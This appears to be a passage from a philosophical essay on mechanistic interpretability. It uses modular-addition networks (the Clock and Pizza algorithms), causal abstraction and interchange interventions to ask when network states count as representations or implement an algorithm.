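A full turn makes no difference to a position on a circle, so the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113. The last weights then give every possible answer $c$ a score, with a coefficient $\alpha_k$ for each frequency:

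$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The score is highest for the correct answer, because every cosine in the sum is then 1.

We can follow the procedure on an ordinary clock, where an hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates 0.5 and −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, so a little noise could push one of them above it. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, solves this problem by putting the neighbours almost opposite the right answer. When the scores from both circles are added, the right answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

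Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the network's activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. The last weights respond almost entirely to ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing. The team also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

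### The same circles, a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. Some used the procedure above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others also put the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On a clock face, the midpoints for 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all lie on one straight line through the centre, because each sum gives 1. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name Pizza.

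This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers that differ by certain amounts, as expected from the algorithm. It got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the two numbers.

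The two networks differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each item in a sequence draws on the others. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply activations, as the Clock requires. The other had fixed attention and used the Pizza, which needs only absolute values. Someone who found the circles but not what each network computes from them would know how both networks encode their inputs, but not which sums each would get wrong when damaged.

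Some circles have little effect on a network's answers. The Pizza network had three extra circles that on their own gave only 16.7% accuracy and played no significant role in its answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect these circles helped early in training and are no longer needed. The first weights in the network of Nanda and colleagues produce a sixth frequency that later stages barely use. A probe could find all these circles, much as it could find the spare hidden unit in the two-switch network.

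McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. In arithmetic modulo 12, for example, the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10 share a position on a circle where each hour is 120°, and 1, 5 and 9 share one where each hour is 90°. If the answer belongs to both groups, it must be 1. The Chinese remainder theorem, a result about remainders, guarantees that groups of this kind pick out a single number. A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact groups, but McCracken and colleagues show that hidden units respond to approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on some circle. They found the same pattern in transformers of both kinds and in ordinary feedforward networks.

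It is less clear how far this analysis extends beyond addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended it to other mathematical operations, but according to McCracken and colleagues, later work on rearrangements of lists found that the networks use a different method. The circles also appear in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that image generators trained to add numbers shown as pictures learn periodic features and combine them by the same identities.

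### What "this state represents an angle" adds

One answer is that talk of representation adds nothing, because the arithmetic is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that every network has a "straightforward explanation", the full record of its calculation for a given input, which proves that the network gives the output it does. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is long and unilluminating. The modular addition network would also need 12,769 of these records, one for each input. The account in terms of circles is far shorter and covers every sum, but its brevity comes from the algorithm. We can state the algorithm without the word "represents", by saying that certain activations are proportional to $\cos(w_k a)$, where $a$ is the number on the label of the active input unit.

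Another answer is that stating the algorithm involves representation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure as "representing numbers as rotations" and composing them. The network itself only multiplies and adds activations. To say that it adds *a and b*, we have to pair its states with numbers, which Egan would call their mathematical content. Ramsey accepted this kind of reasoning when he judged that the input-output notion of representation meets his challenge.

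This gets numbers into the description, but not necessarily the right ones. Take a tiny network that does clock addition with a modulus of 4, and change only the labels on its input and output units:

| Position on the circle | Label for addition, modulus 4 | Label for multiplication, modulus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 90° | 1 | 2 |
| 180° | 2 | 4 |
| 270° | 3 | 3 |

Rotating by 90° and then by 180° gives 270°. Under the first set of labels, the network has computed 1 + 2 = 3, and under the second, 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves 3 after subtracting 5. The same relabeling works for larger prime numbers. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that with a modulus of 113, multiplication of the numbers from 1 to 112 has the structure of a circle with 112 positions. So whether the network adds or multiplies depends on what its inputs and outputs stand for, not on its inner states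 or the operations on them.

The remaining answer is that, as in the tug-of-war network, the match with numbers explains why the output is *right*. The network correctly computes sums that were not in its training data because positions on its circles combine as numbers do.

The training run supports this answer. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies at this stage did not stop it from learning the training sums. Over the next 8,000 passes, the same removal made its performance on those sums worse and worse, although the intact network's performance did not change. The network's correct answers to the training sums therefore had one explanation early on and another later, and only the later one also explains its correct answers to new sums.

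A sceptic can again accept that the states match the numbers without calling the states representations. But it is harder to dismiss the states as mere receptors, because numbers don't cause anything. A state's place among the other states connects it to the number 7, and the network uses that arrangement when it combines two angles. This makes the circles good candidates for Ramsey's structural representations, alongside the diagram of the family tree.

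None of this gives the network any content about the world. Nothing in its training data concerned hours, months or compass bearings, and its states could stand for any of them equally well. Suppose a 12-hour version is built into a meeting planner, which adds the length of a meeting to the time on a wall clock and sets an alarm for the end. The planner may add wrongly if a hidden unit fails, but if the wall clock is an hour slow, the alarm rings at the wrong time even though the addition is correct. We can describe the second mistake as a misrepresentation only by appealing to content about the time of day, which the network gets from the planner around it. The network on its own can make only the first kind of mistake, so it is a good test of whether content about numbers explains anything, but it can't settle the dispute about frogs and flies.

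### Matching a network to an algorithm

The claim that a network runs a certain algorithm needs a standard too. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose causal abstraction. It requires a translation $\tau$ from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating the result must lead to the same place as making the corresponding change in the algorithm:

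$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after a change $i$ to its states, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding change, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the resulting values.

One of their examples has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal, then whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same answer. In the matching network, two hidden units carry out the first check: both are off if the first two inputs are equal, and one is on if they aren't. For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs are equal, so the output is 1. We can then run the network on 1, 0, 0, 0, record the activity of those two hidden units, and copy it into the run on 1, 1, 0, 0. If the network implements the algorithm, the output changes to 0, because the first check now gives "unequal" and the second still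 gives "equal".

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. They score a proposed match by the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A swap is a more specific test than a removal because it checks whether a state has the right effect, as well as whether it matters. In a Clock network, for example, replacing the angle for 50 with the angle for 100 during the sum 50 + 20 should change the answer from 70 to 7. Davies and Khakzar observed in 2024 that researchers had applied the method only to toy models or to a single layer of a larger model.

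A good match also identifies candidates for representations, such as the two hidden units that carry out the first check. Geiger and colleagues warn that if the translation rules are too lax, we may end up with too many candidates.

### When every network matches

In most networks, the value of a variable isn't confined to two units. Researchers therefore apply a reversible transformation to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the transformation. The transformation is usually linear, in effect a rotation of activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

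Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, given some fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it, and that the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.

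This is roughly because, if every input leaves its own pattern of activity, an unrestricted transformation can work like a list of those patterns. It can label some of them "first two equal" and the rest "first two different", even if nothing in the network depends on that distinction. When a swap should produce a certain output, the transformation can pick a pattern from the list that produces it. The transformation itself does the comparing, just as an overly powerful probe can work out a property that the network never computes.

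The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested networks that don't. On a version of the task with four inputs, a network with random weights gave the algorithm's answer after more than 80% of swaps. Another task used sentences such as "Ann and Ben met at the park. Ben gave the book to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm for this task tracks the order of the names. With a complex enough transformation, language models with random weights matched it perfectly, although they can't do the task at all. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

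The dilemma in the title is that researchers who allow only linear transformations may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any transformation, the match means nothing. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise and advise deciding case by case. One of their results suggests that trying the transformation on new inputs is a useful further test. When the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared while they were fitting the transformation, the match largely broke down, as you'd expect if the transformation had only memorized the earlier patterns.

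The dilemma changes Ramsey's 1997 comparison between a doubtful description of what a network's states represent and a seemingly secure account of its processing. The account of the network's arithmetic is secure, but the claim that "it compares the first two inputs" goes beyond the arithmetic, and is true or false only given some limit on how we may interpret the states. Without such limits, algorithmic descriptions are too easy to satisfy, just as representational ones are.

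This doesn't mean that an algorithm needs content about the world, because the limits on a reading can be purely formal, such as requiring it to be linear or to work for new inputs. The modular addition network itself provides a better limit. Its last weights respond to ten directions and almost nothing else, so its later stages determine which reading counts. This makes it an excellent example for defenders of representation who think that content depends on how a system uses its states.

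### When two interpretations are the same

If the Clock and the Pizza can count as two algorithms or as one, we also need to know what makes two interpretations equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Sun and Toneva's test doesn't require knowing either network's interpretation. They alter parts of the first network that make no difference to the task, which yields a variant with the same interpretation. They then check whether the first network's hidden activity is more similar to its variant's than to the second network's, and repeat this for many variants of both networks. If each network is consistently more similar to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably work differently. If it is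 about equally similar to both, the networks get a score near 1, which Sun and Toneva call high congruity.

They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The results on the sentences with two names also fit earlier research, which had found that two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, complete such sentences by different mechanisms. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

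The intermediate score for the sorting algorithms fits the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, since two procedures can differ in detail and still share a general strategy. Sun and Toneva therefore define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Their similarity measure is linear, so it builds in one of the limits that Sutter and colleagues discuss. It also can't detect every difference in content. Two copies of the four-position network, one labelled for addition and one for multiplication, have identical activations, so no comparison of activations could tell them apart.

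### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the states of successful networks correspond to the world. They adapt an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. In their version, the accurate predictions that well-trained networks make about new cases would also be a miracle unless the networks' representations corresponded at least roughly to things in the world.

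The modular addition network supports part of this. Random guessing would get ten new sums right about once in $3 \times 10^{20}$ attempts, so the network's success is not luck. The argument is also right to rest on new cases, because early in training the network got all the training sums right by memorising them, without using the circles.

But ruling out luck doesn't show which states correspond to what. Clock and Pizza networks both succeed, though they use different intermediate states. The leftover circles also match the numbers, yet contribute little to the network's success. The tank network, which had picked up the difference in light, could have passed a test on more photographs from the same morning and afternoon. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that something in a successful network corresponds to something relevant in the cases tested. By Ramsey's standards,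 that isn't enough for representation, since the position of a firing pin also corresponds to something relevant.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to researchers' explanations. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that the activations meet Harding's criteria, the explanation's being badly wrong would be a strange coincidence. Their example is Nanda and colleagues' account of how a network performs modular addition.

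This reasoning fails when a method can fit almost anything, as Sutter and colleagues' results show. Their transformations correctly predicted the effect of every swap in language models with random weights because the transformations were so flexible. The account of modular addition is much less flexible. It captures 95% of the variation in more than 1.4 million output scores with five frequencies and one coefficient for each.
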